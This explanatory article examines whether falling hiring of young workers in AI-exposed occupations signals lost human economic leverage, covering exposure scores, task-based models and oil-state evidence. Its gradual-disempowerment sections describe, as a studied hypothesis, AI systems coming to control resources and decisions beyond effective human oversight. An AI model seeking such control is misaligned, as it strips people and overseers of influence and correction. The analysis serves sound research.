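# Task Models of Automation and Early-Career Employment: Can Job Data Show a Loss of Human Economic Leverage to AI?

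## What would it mean to track a loss of economic power from job data?

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people did before. Economists have long studied its effects on jobs and pay. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, much of this research has focused on artificial intelligence (AI), especially large language models, which read and write text and computer code. The data are mostly counts of jobs by occupation. In the United States, these counts show that employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen behind that of young workers in other occupations. Some people take this as an early sign that employers, and in time governments, will need people less, and that people will lose influence as a result.

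### Tasks, jobs and pay

A task is a unit of work that a firm can assign to a person or to capital (machines and software). An occupation is a bundle of tasks. A claims clerk at an insurance company reads incoming claims, checks them against the policy, phones customers and writes letters. If software takes over the reading, the occupation still exists but has one fewer task.

Suppose an insurer has 100 such clerks and pays each of them $50,000 a year. The employment stock is the number of people in the job on a given day, here 100. Every year 20 clerks leave and the firm hires 20 others, so the hiring flow is 20 a year. The wage bill is the wage times employment, or $5 million, and economists use it to measure how much labor employers demand. If the firm's value added (its sales minus what it buys from other firms) is $8 million, then its labor share, the part of value added that goes to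 workers, is 62.5 percent.

Now the firm installs software that reads claims. The firm dismisses nobody, but over the next year it hires only 10 clerks while 20 leave as usual. Value added rises to $9 million and the clerks' wage to $52,000. The table shows two versions of that year, one in which the firm does nothing else and one in which it also creates five jobs, at $80,000 each, for people who check the software's decisions and handle appeals.

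| | Before | After, no new jobs | After, five new jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| All employees | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Wage bill | $5.00 million | $4.68 million | $5.08 million |
| Labor share | 62.5% | 52.0% | 56.4% |

A researcher who counts clerks finds the same 10 percent drop in both versions. But in the version with five new jobs, the firm spends more on labor than it did at the start. In both versions, the labor share falls while the remaining clerks earn more. If the firm recruits its clerks mostly from people in their early twenties, the youngest group shrinks fastest, even though nobody has lost a job.

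### A model, a decline and a hypothesis

The model comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who treat production as a set of tasks divided between labor and capital. When capital takes over tasks that people did, labor demand and the labor share fall (the displacement effect). Both rise when new tasks appear in which people have the advantage (the reinstatement effect). Cheaper production also lets firms sell more, which raises labor demand (the productivity effect). In the insurer's case, the claims software displaces labor and the five new jobs reinstate some of it.

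The decline is a pattern in payroll records. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) estimate that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations is about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed ones. The gap seems to come mainly from fewer hires, as at the insurer, rather than more departures.

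According to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's participation, so humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, even without a sudden takeover.

### From job counts to influence

Anyone who wants to get from the payroll records to a conclusion about influence has to accept five statements.

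1. Employment falls in occupations with high AI exposure.
2. AI is the cause of the fall.
3. Across the whole economy, displacement exceeds reinstatement.
4. Labor's economic position weakens.
5. People can constrain AI-driven decisions less than before.

Each of these claims can be false even if all the claims above it are true. The first, that employment has fallen in exposed occupations, depends on which occupations count as exposed, and the rankings differ. For example, a 2026 review from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, notes that several clerical and office administration jobs rank high on how much AI could do in them but low on how much the people in them use it.

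A real fall may have a cause other than AI. Exposed occupations are largely desk jobs, which employers may have overhired for during the pandemic and many of which suit remote work. Brookings also lists exposure to tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers among the differences that could correlate with AI exposure. A comparison of more and less exposed jobs therefore mixes the effects of all these differences with any effect of AI.

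Even if AI caused the fall, that would not show that displacement outweighs the creation of new tasks across the economy, because the gains may appear in different places from the losses. New tasks may appear in other occupations, among older workers in the same occupation, or in occupations that do not yet have a statistical code. Studies of exposure and employment start from a list of existing occupations, so they are poorly suited to finding new ones. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, note that young people who are not hired may stay in their current jobs, take different ones or return to school. Many would not appear as unemployed either, since people entering the labor market often have no previous occupation on record and some stop looking for work.

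Displacement does not by definition weaken workers' economic position. If displacement exceeds reinstatement, the labor share tends to fall, but total pay can still rise if output grows fast enough. Whether workers are then in a weaker position depends on whether "position" means what they can buy or their share of the economy's income. For a question about power, the share is probably the better measure because power is relative, but that is a judgment, and employment data can't be used to settle it.

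Economic leverage is the ability to influence decisions because others need one's work, spending or taxes. People also have other sources of influence. Retired people do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. A population that earned less from work could keep its influence through elections, courts or the ownership of capital, at least for a time. People could also lose influence while keeping their jobs. If the insurer let software decide every claim but kept all 100 clerks to sign the letters, the job count would stay the same even though the clerks no longer had a say in the decisions.

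If someone gives each of the five statements an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones above it are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. The total probability that people lose influence may be higher, because they might also lose it for reasons unrelated to the hiring of beginners.

### How researchers score AI exposure

Researchers need a score to sort occupations by their exposure to AI. They build these scores mainly by judging what AI could do or by counting what people use it for. Both methods usually start from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that breaks occupations down into tasks.

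The most widely used ratings of what AI could do come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They worked with 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations and asked of each whether a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half at the same quality. A task gets the rating E1 if the model alone could do this, E2 if it would take additional software built on top of the model, and E0 if neither would help enough. Three scores for each occupation follow from the ratings:

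- α (alpha) is the share of tasks rated E1.
- β (beta) is the share rated E1 plus half the share rated E2.
- ζ (zeta) is the share rated E1 or E2.

Tasks that O\*NET marks as core count double. Suppose an occupation has four core tasks (one E1, two E2 and one E0) and two supplementary tasks (one E1 and one E0). The weights add up to 10, with E1 tasks accounting for 3 and E2 tasks for 4, so α is 0.3, β is 0.5 and ζ is 0.7. The same job is therefore 30 or 70 percent exposed, depending on how much software one expects firms to build. Most later work uses β.

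Eloundou and colleagues had both people and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, rate the tasks. They acknowledged that their exposure score does not separate tasks in which AI would help a worker from tasks in which it would replace one, and does not forecast when anyone will adopt the technology. They also acknowledged that the human raters knew language models well but came from few occupations. They doubted whether a job can be reduced to a list of tasks, and wrote that their analysis would largely fail if it cannot. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) add in *AI Exposure Scores* that the ratings describe the models of early 2023 and American workplaces, and leave out tacit knowledge and work that depends on trust and relationships. The date matters because today's models can do many things that those of 2023 could not.

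Rerunning the old test with a newer model does not solve this. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the same rubric and tasks to three newer models and found a 3.6-fold spread in average exposure. Northwestern University's summary of the study, *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, puts the range at 14 to 51 percent of the average job's tasks. Accountants rank as highly exposed in the ratings from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and much lower in those from Google's Gemini 2.5. Some of the spread may reflect real differences in what the models can do. But the choice of rater also changed the employment results that Yin and colleagues got from the scores. At county level, it turned a significant negative estimate into an insignificant positive one.

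Usage-based measures replace these judgments with records of how people use AI. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) used software to match a million conversations with Claude to the closest O\*NET task. In 57 percent of conversations, the user learned from the model or refined something with it (augmentation), and in 43 percent the user handed the task over (automation). *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot and separated the user's goal from the AI's action. When a cook asks how to repair a dishwasher, for example, the goal is a repair and the action is giving technical advice. The study's score for an occupation adds up the work activities that appear often enough in the conversations, weighting each by how often the AI completed the user's task, how much of the activity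 it could handle and how important the activity is to the job. These scores have a correlation of 0.73 with the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues.

Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic combined the two approaches in March 2026. Their "observed exposure" counts a task only if the 2023 ratings class it as feasible and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Automated use gets full weight and augmentation gets half. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of the tasks, but measured coverage was 33 percent. They never saw Claude authorize drug refills, for example, although the 2023 ratings class that task as fully exposed. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) points out that a hybrid measure of this kind cannot serve as independent evidence that people have adopted AI, because it is partly based on feasibility ratings.

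Conversation records come from chatbot users, who are not a representative sample of the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, measure the mismatch by dividing an occupation's share of conversations by its share of employment. Computing and mathematical jobs account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 3.4 percent of US employment, a ratio of about 9. For food preparation, the ratio is about 0.08. When Yin and Ogut rebuilt the hybrid score with conversations from different sources and changed nothing else, the estimated effect on employment varied by a factor of 1.9. Switching from Claude's consumer users to its business customers reversed the sign of the estimate.

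Surveys can reach people whom chat records leave out. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked a nationally representative sample of US workers which of their tasks they use generative AI for. The β score accounts for about 40 percent of the variation in use across occupations, so it is informative but leaves most of the variation unexplained. The gap between predicted and actual use is starkest for receptionists. Based on their ζ score, 54 percent would be expected to use AI at work, but only 7.6 percent do. Bick and colleagues also show how chat records mislead about occupations. Software that classifies conversations usually has no information about the user's job, and it classifies more than 15 percent of ChatGPT messages as editing written material, a task that O\*NET lists only for occupations with 2.4 percent of workers.

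Feasibility ratings and conversation counts do not measure what an employer does next. Handa and colleagues could not tell whether people used the output of their conversations or even worked in the occupation that the task belongs to. Anthropic (2026) began to survey its users in April 2026 for this reason. Both kinds of score also omit new tasks until O\*NET lists them. For the insurer, either method would give "claims clerk" a single score, which would be the same whether or not the firm had halved its recruitment, raised wages or created five jobs to check the software.

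## Why might people's influence over the economy depend on their work?

A company that needs workers has to offer them something, and a government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) bases its hypothesis of the same name on this observation. The argument also appeared in the July 2025 proceedings of ICML, a large machine-learning conference.

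### From needing people to serving them

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that markets and governments mostly produce what people want. They call this alignment, and they leave aside whether the results are just. In their example, someone in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and the customer can pay because they also do work that others want. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP and pay for labor is about 60 percent, so people account for most of the demand and, through their work, most of the supply.

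The argument depends only on the claim that things would be worse if whatever now ties these systems to human wants went away. That can be true even if the present isn't so good, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves mention human trafficking and the tobacco industry's decades of lobbying.

People influence the economy in two ways. They have explicit influence when they steer it on purpose, for example by voting, striking, boycotting a company or refusing to work for it. They have implicit influence when a system needs their labor and thought, even if nobody is trying to steer it. For example, a government that wants a productive economy has to fund schools, whatever its leaders think of schooling. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit influence matters more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

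Cheap AI labor would weaken both explicit and implicit influence. A strike loses its force if the employer can have software do the same tasks the next morning, and a boycott hurts less when the boycotters account for less of the spending. An industry that people refuse to work in because they consider it harmful could use AI instead. Implicit influence could disappear without anyone deciding to abolish it, since a firm that uses AI labor has fewer workers to keep content.

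Kulveit and colleagues add that AI would pursue existing bad incentives more effectively. If an addictive product is profitable, AI could help sell more of it, even if no workers were replaced. They also expect problems in one system to spread to the others, because companies can use economic power to gain political influence and win rules that favor them further. At the end of the process they describe, humans cannot command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps permanently, and may go extinct.

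Some of these steps need much more evidence than others. Standard economics holds that workers have less bargaining power when employers have a cheap alternative. The final outcome requires people to lose influence over the economy, the state and culture together, and nobody to reverse the loss in time. A reader can accept that AI will weaken workers' bargaining power and still think the final outcome unlikely. Employment data could at most provide evidence about the early steps.

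### Losing a share and losing a living

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off or get richer, but their share of economic influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich by conventional measures.

Workers can earn more while directing a smaller share of the economy's income. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income, and workers receive 60 of them. AI then doubles output to 200, while the labor share falls to 40 percent. Workers now receive 80 units, a third more, but they direct 40 percent of the economy's income instead of 60. Now suppose that AI companies bid for the same land and electricity as households, and that the prices of housing, energy and food double. Workers who spend all their pay on these things can buy a third less than they could at the start.

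Kulveit and colleagues describe other routes to the second outcome. Producers might stop making resource-intensive goods for people if serving AI operations paid better, and the supply chains behind those goods would decay. Financial markets might move too fast for people to take part. Meanwhile, some things, such as entertainment, could stay cheap.

The example doesn't specify who receives the other 60 percent. If shareholders receive it, workers have lost influence to other people, but humanity as a whole has lost none. The full thesis requires AI systems to control a growing share of the resources or make a growing share of the decisions about them. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen, and think some AI systems may even effectively come to own themselves. Because a falling labor share could reflect either a shift from workers to owners or a shift from people to machines, they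 also propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from those of labor and capital.

### Four channels of leverage

Work gives people leverage in several ways, and AI would have to replace something different to close each of them.

Of the ways work gives people influence over the economy, income has the broadest effect. The claims clerks at the insurer spend their pay on rent, groceries and car repairs, and other firms compete to supply them. People would keep this influence even if AI took over many jobs, as long as they found other work at similar pay. Most people would lose it only if AI replaced labor as the main source of household income. Even then, shareholders would keep buying things, so human wants would still direct production, but they would be the wants of fewer and richer people. Human wants would stop directing production entirely only if AI systems decided what to buy as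 well as what to make.

The strength of a threat to withhold labor depends on how quickly the employer can find a substitute. If all 100 claims clerks at an insurer walk out, claims pile up. The firm can defeat the strike with software only if the software can handle every task needed to pay claims and the firm can switch to it before customers leave. If the software can settle only nine claims in ten, the few clerks who can settle the rest may be harder to do without than before, while their colleagues have little bargaining power left. Even without replacing anyone, an employer may be able to hold down wages by making a believable threat to do so.

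Governments depend on citizens for taxes and for the labor of officials, police and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this reliance pushed states to become more responsive. A state that needed skilled workers and a motivated army had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. To end the reliance on taxes, AI would have to produce income that a government can collect without taxing wages or household spending. AI that only makes workers more productive would leave the government just as dependent on them. To end the reliance on staff, AI would have to do the surveillance, policing and fighting, because people in those jobs can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Software that reads insurance claims does not reduce this reliance.

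Finally, people influence the economy through the judgment they use inside organizations. A clerk who thinks a rejection is unfair can phone the customer, ask a supervisor or read the rule generously. Officials who apply the law have similar discretion. AI would remove this influence only if it took over the authority to decide, and not just the work of preparing decisions. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to hand over that authority, since a company that insists on close human oversight would be slower than its rivals. They also doubt that people could meaningfully oversee AI labor that is too fast, large-scale and complex to follow. This channel is the hardest to measure, and money cannot restore it, because a clerk who receives her old salary as a pension keeps her purchasing power but no longer has a say in anyone's claim.

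A drop in hiring among 22-to-25-year-olds probably causes only a small immediate loss of leverage, because people that age usually earn less than their older colleagues, pay less tax and make few important decisions. The longer-run effect could be larger. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing in human skills that they expect AI to replace. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more necessary, which speeds up the replacement. The drop in hiring would be an early stage of this loop if firms are hiring fewer beginners because they expect not to need experts later, but not if they are waiting out a weak market.

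### Do governments that need citizens less answer to them less?

The thesis assumes that those who depend on people's work will respond to what those people want, but there are plain counterexamples in both directions. Slaveholders in the American South depended heavily on enslaved workers and gave them no say. Dependence gives leverage only to people who can withhold what others need, and slavery existed to prevent workers from withholding their labor. In the other direction, governments spend heavily on children, who pay almost no tax and cannot strike. A defender of the thesis could answer that working adults vote for that spending, so it still relies on the influence of people whose work the economy depends on.

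Oil-rich countries offer a closer test. Political scientists call a government a "rentier state" if it is funded largely by income from abroad, such as oil revenue, which only a small part of the population helps to produce. Such a government can tax its citizens lightly or not at all. If governments respond to their citizens because they depend on them, rentier states should be less democratic than similar countries without oil. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states to illustrate their thesis.

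Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each government from 0 (fully autocratic) to 10 (fully democratic). Countries whose oil exports were a larger share of GDP tended to have lower scores five years later, after controlling for their earlier score, income, Muslim population and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. In his model, oil lowers the score by about 1.5 points for a country as reliant on it as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait were in the mid-1990s. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and farm products did not. This difference fits the thesis, because farming employs many more people for the same export value. But farm exports also bring governments less money, so the difference could come from governments' need for workers, from their revenue, or from both.

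Ross then tested possible explanations for oil's effect on democracy. Governments that raised more of their revenue through taxes on goods, income and profits were more democratic, and adding this variable shrank the estimated effect of oil by 17 percent. The loss of the tax relationship could therefore account for some of the effect, but not most of it. The link between taxes and democracy also faded when he allowed two or three years for it to work instead of one. Adding government consumption, his measure of spending that might buy off opposition, shrank the oil effect by 7 percent, and adding military spending shrank it by 6 percent. Ross regarded these tests as suggestive because the data were incomplete. The tax results give only modest support to the idea that governments listen to citizens because they need to tax them.

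The main result may also reflect the many other differences between countries with and without oil that a handful of control variables cannot capture. A common remedy is a fixed-effects model, which compares each country with itself over time to remove the influence of anything permanent about it, such as its geography. Ross reported in a footnote that oil was no longer statistically significant when he used one.

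Haber and Menaldo (2011) centered their critique, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, on this problem, arguing that lasting differences between countries could produce the whole correlation. A country with weak institutions, for example, might be both undemocratic and unable to develop industries other than oil. They assembled data going back to 1800, used fixed effects to control for such differences, and found no systematic tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy. They also examined the histories of 53 resource-reliant countries and concluded that resource wealth appeared to have harmed democracy in at most eight.

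Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change*. They reanalyzed the same data and agreed that oil had no clear effect on democracy before the 1970s. But few countries produced much oil then. Only four produced at least $100 worth per person in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. More importantly, a few international companies kept most of the profits until governments nationalized the industry or forced better contracts on it in the 1970s. When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect to change around 1980, they found that oil strongly inhibited democratization afterwards, even with fixed effects. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, though the two rates had been almost the same over the previous four decades. Most of the countries in the 53 histories did become somewhat more democratic, but countries without oil improved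 much more.

The reply's argument about timing is persuasive. If oil countries had simply been likely to stay autocratic anyway, the gap should not have opened just when the money began to reach their governments. But the money both freed rulers from needing their citizens' taxes and let them pay for patronage and police. Kulveit and colleagues base their thesis mostly on citizens no longer being needed, although they also expect AI to strengthen surveillance and policing.

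It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI. The later debate is mainly about autocracies that fail to become democratic, whereas the worry about AI in the United States is that an established democracy could decay. In Ross's model, the effect is also much smaller in richer countries. In a country of 20 million people with no earlier oil, a field producing $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score by 0.93 points if income per person was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. Ross noted that large discoveries had no discernible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

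AI money would also reach governments by a different route. Private companies currently earn the profits from AI, much as oil companies earned the profits from oil before the 1970s, and a government would get its share by taxing them. Ross grouped taxes on profits with taxes on wages and sales as the kind of revenue associated with democracy, so his results cannot show whether a state that depended on taxes from a few AI companies would behave like one that depends on taxes from millions of workers.

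On the other hand, oil money replaced only the taxes that states need from people. Every oil state still needed human soldiers, officials and engineers. If AI could do their work too, the danger would be greater than the history of oil states suggests. For now, the oil evidence makes it credible that a government answers less to citizens whose taxes it does not need, at least where democracy is not yet established. It gives little reason to expect a rich democracy to collapse only because its government no longer needs those taxes.

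### Votes, capital and transfers

The most obvious objection to the thesis is that voting rights do not depend on having a job, so a country could automate most of its work and still hold elections in which every adult has one vote. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections might continue, but think they could matter less. Politicians would rely on AI to draft laws and advise on them, voters would find the results hard to follow, and a government with automated police would have less to fear from protest. A government that no longer needed its citizens as workers and taxpayers would also lose less by restricting their rights.

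That last point explains why a government might be tempted, but not how it would get past courts, rival parties and an electorate that can still remove it. Norway exported fuel worth about 13 percent of its GDP in the mid-1990s and remained a full democracy. But it was already a democracy before it found oil, and its citizens kept working and paying taxes, so its example shows only that strong institutions can survive when a government partly stops depending on its citizens. The objection from votes is therefore strongest for the near future, while governments still need people for most things.

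People could also keep their economic influence by owning capital. If every household held shares in the companies that build and use AI, a falling labor share would move income from their wages to their dividends. Kulveit and colleagues agree that owning capital could keep people prosperous, but they cite Beren Millidge's argument that it does not preserve power when technology changes quickly. The English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the aristocrats owned land while others owned the factories. A fund that held shares across the whole economy would own the new industries as well as the old. The aristocrats also lost power to other people, not to AI.

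Ownership has two other problems. Many households own few shares, so someone would have to give them more. Their property would also be safe only if the government were willing to enforce their claim to it. If governments respect ordinary people because they depend on them economically, shareholders without other leverage would have to rely on goodwill or the courts.

A government could redistribute AI profits by taxing them and paying every citizen an income, which would restore household demand even if nobody had a job. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would shift the burden from the economy to the state. Citizens would come to depend on the state's payments as the state's need for their taxes declined, giving it economic leverage over them. The policy would work only as long as the state stayed responsive to its citizens, and its need for their taxes is one reason it is responsive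 today.

This is a serious reply, but it doesn't show that transfers must fail. The danger depends on how much discretion officials have, because a payment that goes to everyone under a fixed rule is harder to use as a threat than one they can grant or withhold case by case. The oil evidence is of little help here because Ross measured government spending on purchases and salaries, not cash payments to households. Transfers also wouldn't restore the other channels of influence, such as the ability to strike or the clerk's say over a claim, though a guaranteed income might help people organize politically if it were secure enough.

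To help people keep their influence, Kulveit and colleagues discuss rules that would keep humans in charge of critical decisions, limits on AI systems' ownership of assets, and higher taxes on AI revenue. They regard such measures mostly as stopgaps. Each would give up some of the value that AI could create, so companies would have a reason to evade the measures, and countries that adopted them could fall behind those that did not. The measures would need wide international agreement, and Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan.

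All of these replies assume that AI becomes a cheaper substitute for most human work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones. A calculator does arithmetic, for example, but someone still has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, think AI may be different because it can also work out which sum to do, and so could compete for the new tasks as well as the old. If new tasks for people keep appearing fast enough, employers will keep needing workers and most of the argument won't apply.

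## How do displacement and reinstatement work in the task model?

Whether employers keep needing people depends on how fast machines take over existing tasks and how fast new tasks for people appear. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) use a few equations to link each process to workers' total pay.

### Tasks on a line

Making a shirt takes design, spinning, weaving and dyeing, but also accounting, marketing and transport. Acemoglu and Restrepo place all the tasks a product requires on a line from N−1 to N, so its length is always 1. People's advantage over machines is greater for tasks further to the right. Capital does the tasks to the left of a point I, which marks how far automation has gone, and people do the rest.

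Automation moves I to the right. Inventing new tasks moves N to the right. Because the line's length stays at 1, its left end moves right too, so new tasks for people replace the oldest tasks, which machines were doing.

The model assumes that capital is cheaper than labor in every task that capital can do, so firms automate as soon as they can. In practice, people may keep doing a task that AI could do because they cost less. Exposure scores based on what AI could do can therefore overstate how many tasks have shifted from people to machines.

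Output combines all the tasks on the line. Once firms have spread their labor and capital over the tasks, output is

Y = Π · [Γ^(1/σ) · (A_L · L)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−Γ)^(1/σ) · (A_K · K)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y | Output, measured as value added |
| L, K | Amounts of labor and capital |
| A_L, A_K | Productivity of labor and of capital, across all the tasks that each performs |
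| σ | Elasticity of substitution: how easily more of one task makes up for less of another |
| Γ | Task content of production: the share of tasks that labor performs, adjusted for productivity |
| Π | Productivity gained by giving tasks to whichever of labor and capital is cheaper |

Γ and Π both depend on I and N. The value of σ is low when the tasks in a business depend on each other. For example, an insurer cannot make up for unread claims by writing more letters. Acemoglu and Restrepo set σ to 0.8 in their estimates.

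The labor share, s_L, follows from the same equation. With W for the wage and R for the rental rate of capital (what it costs to use a machine for a period), it is

s_L = 1 / [1 + ((1−Γ)/Γ) · ((R/A_K) / (W/A_L))^(1−σ)]

W/A_L is the effective wage, the cost of labor adjusted for its productivity, and R/A_K is the equivalent for capital. The labor share can therefore change only if relative effective prices change or if the allocation of tasks between labor and capital changes.

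When σ is 1, the price term drops out, every task receives the same share of spending, and the labor share equals N−I, the length of the part of the line where people do the tasks. If N is 1 and I is 0.40, workers get 60 percent of value added.

### What the older view leaves out

Economists traditionally modeled output without tasks, as Y = F(A_K · K, A_L · L), a function of capital and labor in which technology only multiplies the productivity of one or the other. Acemoglu and Restrepo object that this describes a welding robot poorly. The robot lets capital do a task it could not do before, without making human welders or existing machines in general more productive.

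The choice matters because the older view makes it hard for technology to hurt workers. Productivity gains of this kind don't change the labor share when σ is 1, and they change it only slightly when σ is 0.8. For example, if Γ is 0.6 and the effective prices of labor and capital are equal, the labor share is 60 percent. If the effective wage then rises by 10 percent relative to the effective price of capital, the labor share rises to only 60.5 percent. Under the same assumptions, the formulas in Acemoglu and Restrepo's appendix imply that a 1 percent gain in either A_L or A_K raises labor demand by about 0.5 percent.

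The older view fits some uses of AI. If the insurer's software already reads all the claims and a new version reads them faster, it takes over no new tasks from people. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this a deepening of automation. In their model, it raises labor demand because the remaining human tasks become more valuable as output grows. Better AI therefore harms workers in the model only when it takes over tasks that people still do.

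### What automation does to pay

The wage bill is value added times the labor share. Automation raises value added by making production cheaper (the productivity effect) and lowers the labor share by taking tasks away from people (the displacement effect).

In the industry that automates, the productivity effect can't offset the fall in the labor share caused by displacement. On its own, the productivity effect would raise the wage bill and value added by the same percentage, so the labor share, which is the ratio of the two, wouldn't change. The wage bill itself can rise or fall, depending on whether the productivity effect outweighs the displacement effect.

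In the example with σ equal to 1, suppose automation raises I from 0.40 to 0.50. The labor share falls from 60 to 50 percent. If output was 100, the wage bill was 60, and output now has to rise 20 percent, to 120, to keep the wage bill at 60.

How much output rises depends on how much money the machines save. With σ equal to 1 and fixed amounts of labor and capital, the appendix formulas reduce to

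effect of a small rise in I on the log wage bill = ln(labor's cost / capital's cost) − 1/(N−I)

where the costs are those of doing the task at the boundary. The logarithm is the productivity effect, and the last term is the displacement effect. The table applies this to the rise in I from 0.40 to 0.50, for machines that cost different amounts compared with the workers they replace.

| Average machine cost, as a share of labor's cost in the same tasks | Output | Labor share | Wage bill |
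|---|---|---|---|
| (before automation) | 100.0 | 60% | 60.0 |
| 95% | 100.5 | 50% | 50.3 |
| 50% | 107.2 | 50% | 53.6 |
| about 16% | 120.0 | 50% | 60.0 |
| 10% | 125.9 | 50% | 62.9 |

Machines that do the work at half the cost of human workers reduce total pay by about 11 percent. Machines must cost about one-sixth as much as human workers before total pay returns to its original level.

As automation proceeds, machines must be cheaper relative to labor to keep the wage bill from falling. When people do 60 percent of the tasks, automating one more small task leaves the wage bill unchanged if the machine is about 5 times cheaper than labor. When people do 30 percent, the machine has to be about 28 times cheaper, because each task lost is a larger share of the tasks people still do.

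The long run would probably be better for workers than these numbers suggest, because they are calculated with a fixed amount of capital. Automation makes capital more useful, so firms will want more of it, and in the model more capital raises the demand for labor. In the extreme case, where firms can rent as many machines as they like at an unchanged price, the savings from automation go to workers through higher wages, because machine owners cannot raise rents and competition prevents firms from keeping the savings. The labor share still falls. Whether automation lowers total pay therefore depends partly on how quickly the supply of machines (for AI, mostly chips, data centers and electricity) can grow.

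### Why mediocre machines are the worst case

Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that brilliant machines threaten jobs and wages less than "so-so technologies", which are just good enough for firms to adopt but save little. The table's 95 percent row is an example. If the insurer pays a clerk $50,000 and software to do the same work costs $47,500, the firm has a reason to switch, and the clerk loses the whole job for a saving of $2,500. A saving that small barely lowers the price of insurance, so it creates little demand for other workers.

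Their example is automated customer service, which replaced human agents with systems that many people consider worse. In 2019 they also suspected that several uses of AI belonged in this group, because AI was being applied to tasks that machines still did poorly. Today's models are far better at many of those tasks, which should raise the productivity effect of automating each one. But they can also take over many more tasks. The argument about so-so technologies compares machines that displace the same amount of labor, so it doesn't imply that workers are safe from very capable AI.

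Automation is also more likely to raise labor demand where workers are scarce and well paid, because replacing expensive workers saves more money than replacing cheap ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that this may be why automation seems to have had better effects in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where middle-aged production workers are scarce, than in the United States. By the same reasoning, if beginners in office jobs are cheap for the work they do, automating their tasks saves little and is less likely to raise labor demand.

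Effects on other industries can reduce workers' losses from automation or add to them. In a hypothetical economy with a total value added of 100, half comes from insurance, with a labor share of 60 percent, and half from nursing care, with a labor share of 80 percent. Workers receive 70. Automation then cuts the labor share in insurance to 50 percent. If nothing else changes, workers receive 65. But if insurance gets cheaper and people spend the difference on care, so that insurance shrinks to 40 and care grows to 60, workers receive 68. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the composition effect. This is why they say automation always lowers the labor share of its own industry but only tends to lower that of the whole economy.

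### What new tasks do to pay

New tasks raise both parts of the wage bill, the labor share and output. The labor share rises because people do a larger part of the work (the reinstatement effect). Output rises because firms adopt a new task only if it uses resources more productively than the old task it replaces. In the model, new tasks therefore always increase labor demand, however small the gain in output.

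In the example, automation has left N at 1 and I at 0.50. Now N rises to 1.10, so the line runs from 0.10 to 1.10. Machines do the tasks up to 0.50 and people do the rest, which brings the labor share back to 60 percent. Even if this was so-so automation that left output at 100.5, the wage bill is now at least 60.3, slightly more than at the start.

This full recovery assumes that new tasks replace old ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo's appendix has a version in which new tasks add to the old ones, so the line runs from 0 to N and gets longer. Raising N to 1.10 then brings the labor share to only 54.5 percent, and N must rise to 1.25 for the share to reach 60 percent. Every effect has the same direction in both versions, but workers need more new tasks in the second to regain their original share. The second version seems closer to the insurer, whose software keeps reading claims while people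 handle appeals.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) apply this logic to AI in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. They distinguish technologies that make labor more productive, make capital more productive, automate tasks, level out differences in expertise, or create new tasks. They consider only creating new tasks unambiguously good for workers, because it generates demand for expertise that people did not need before.

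*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) simulates households, firms, a government and foreign owners as AI and robots take over work, and varies how strongly new tasks offset automation. The labor share settles at about 40 percent with no new tasks and about 60 percent when new tasks balance automation. Output is slightly lower in the second case because workers save less of their income than owners of capital do, which leaves less for investment.

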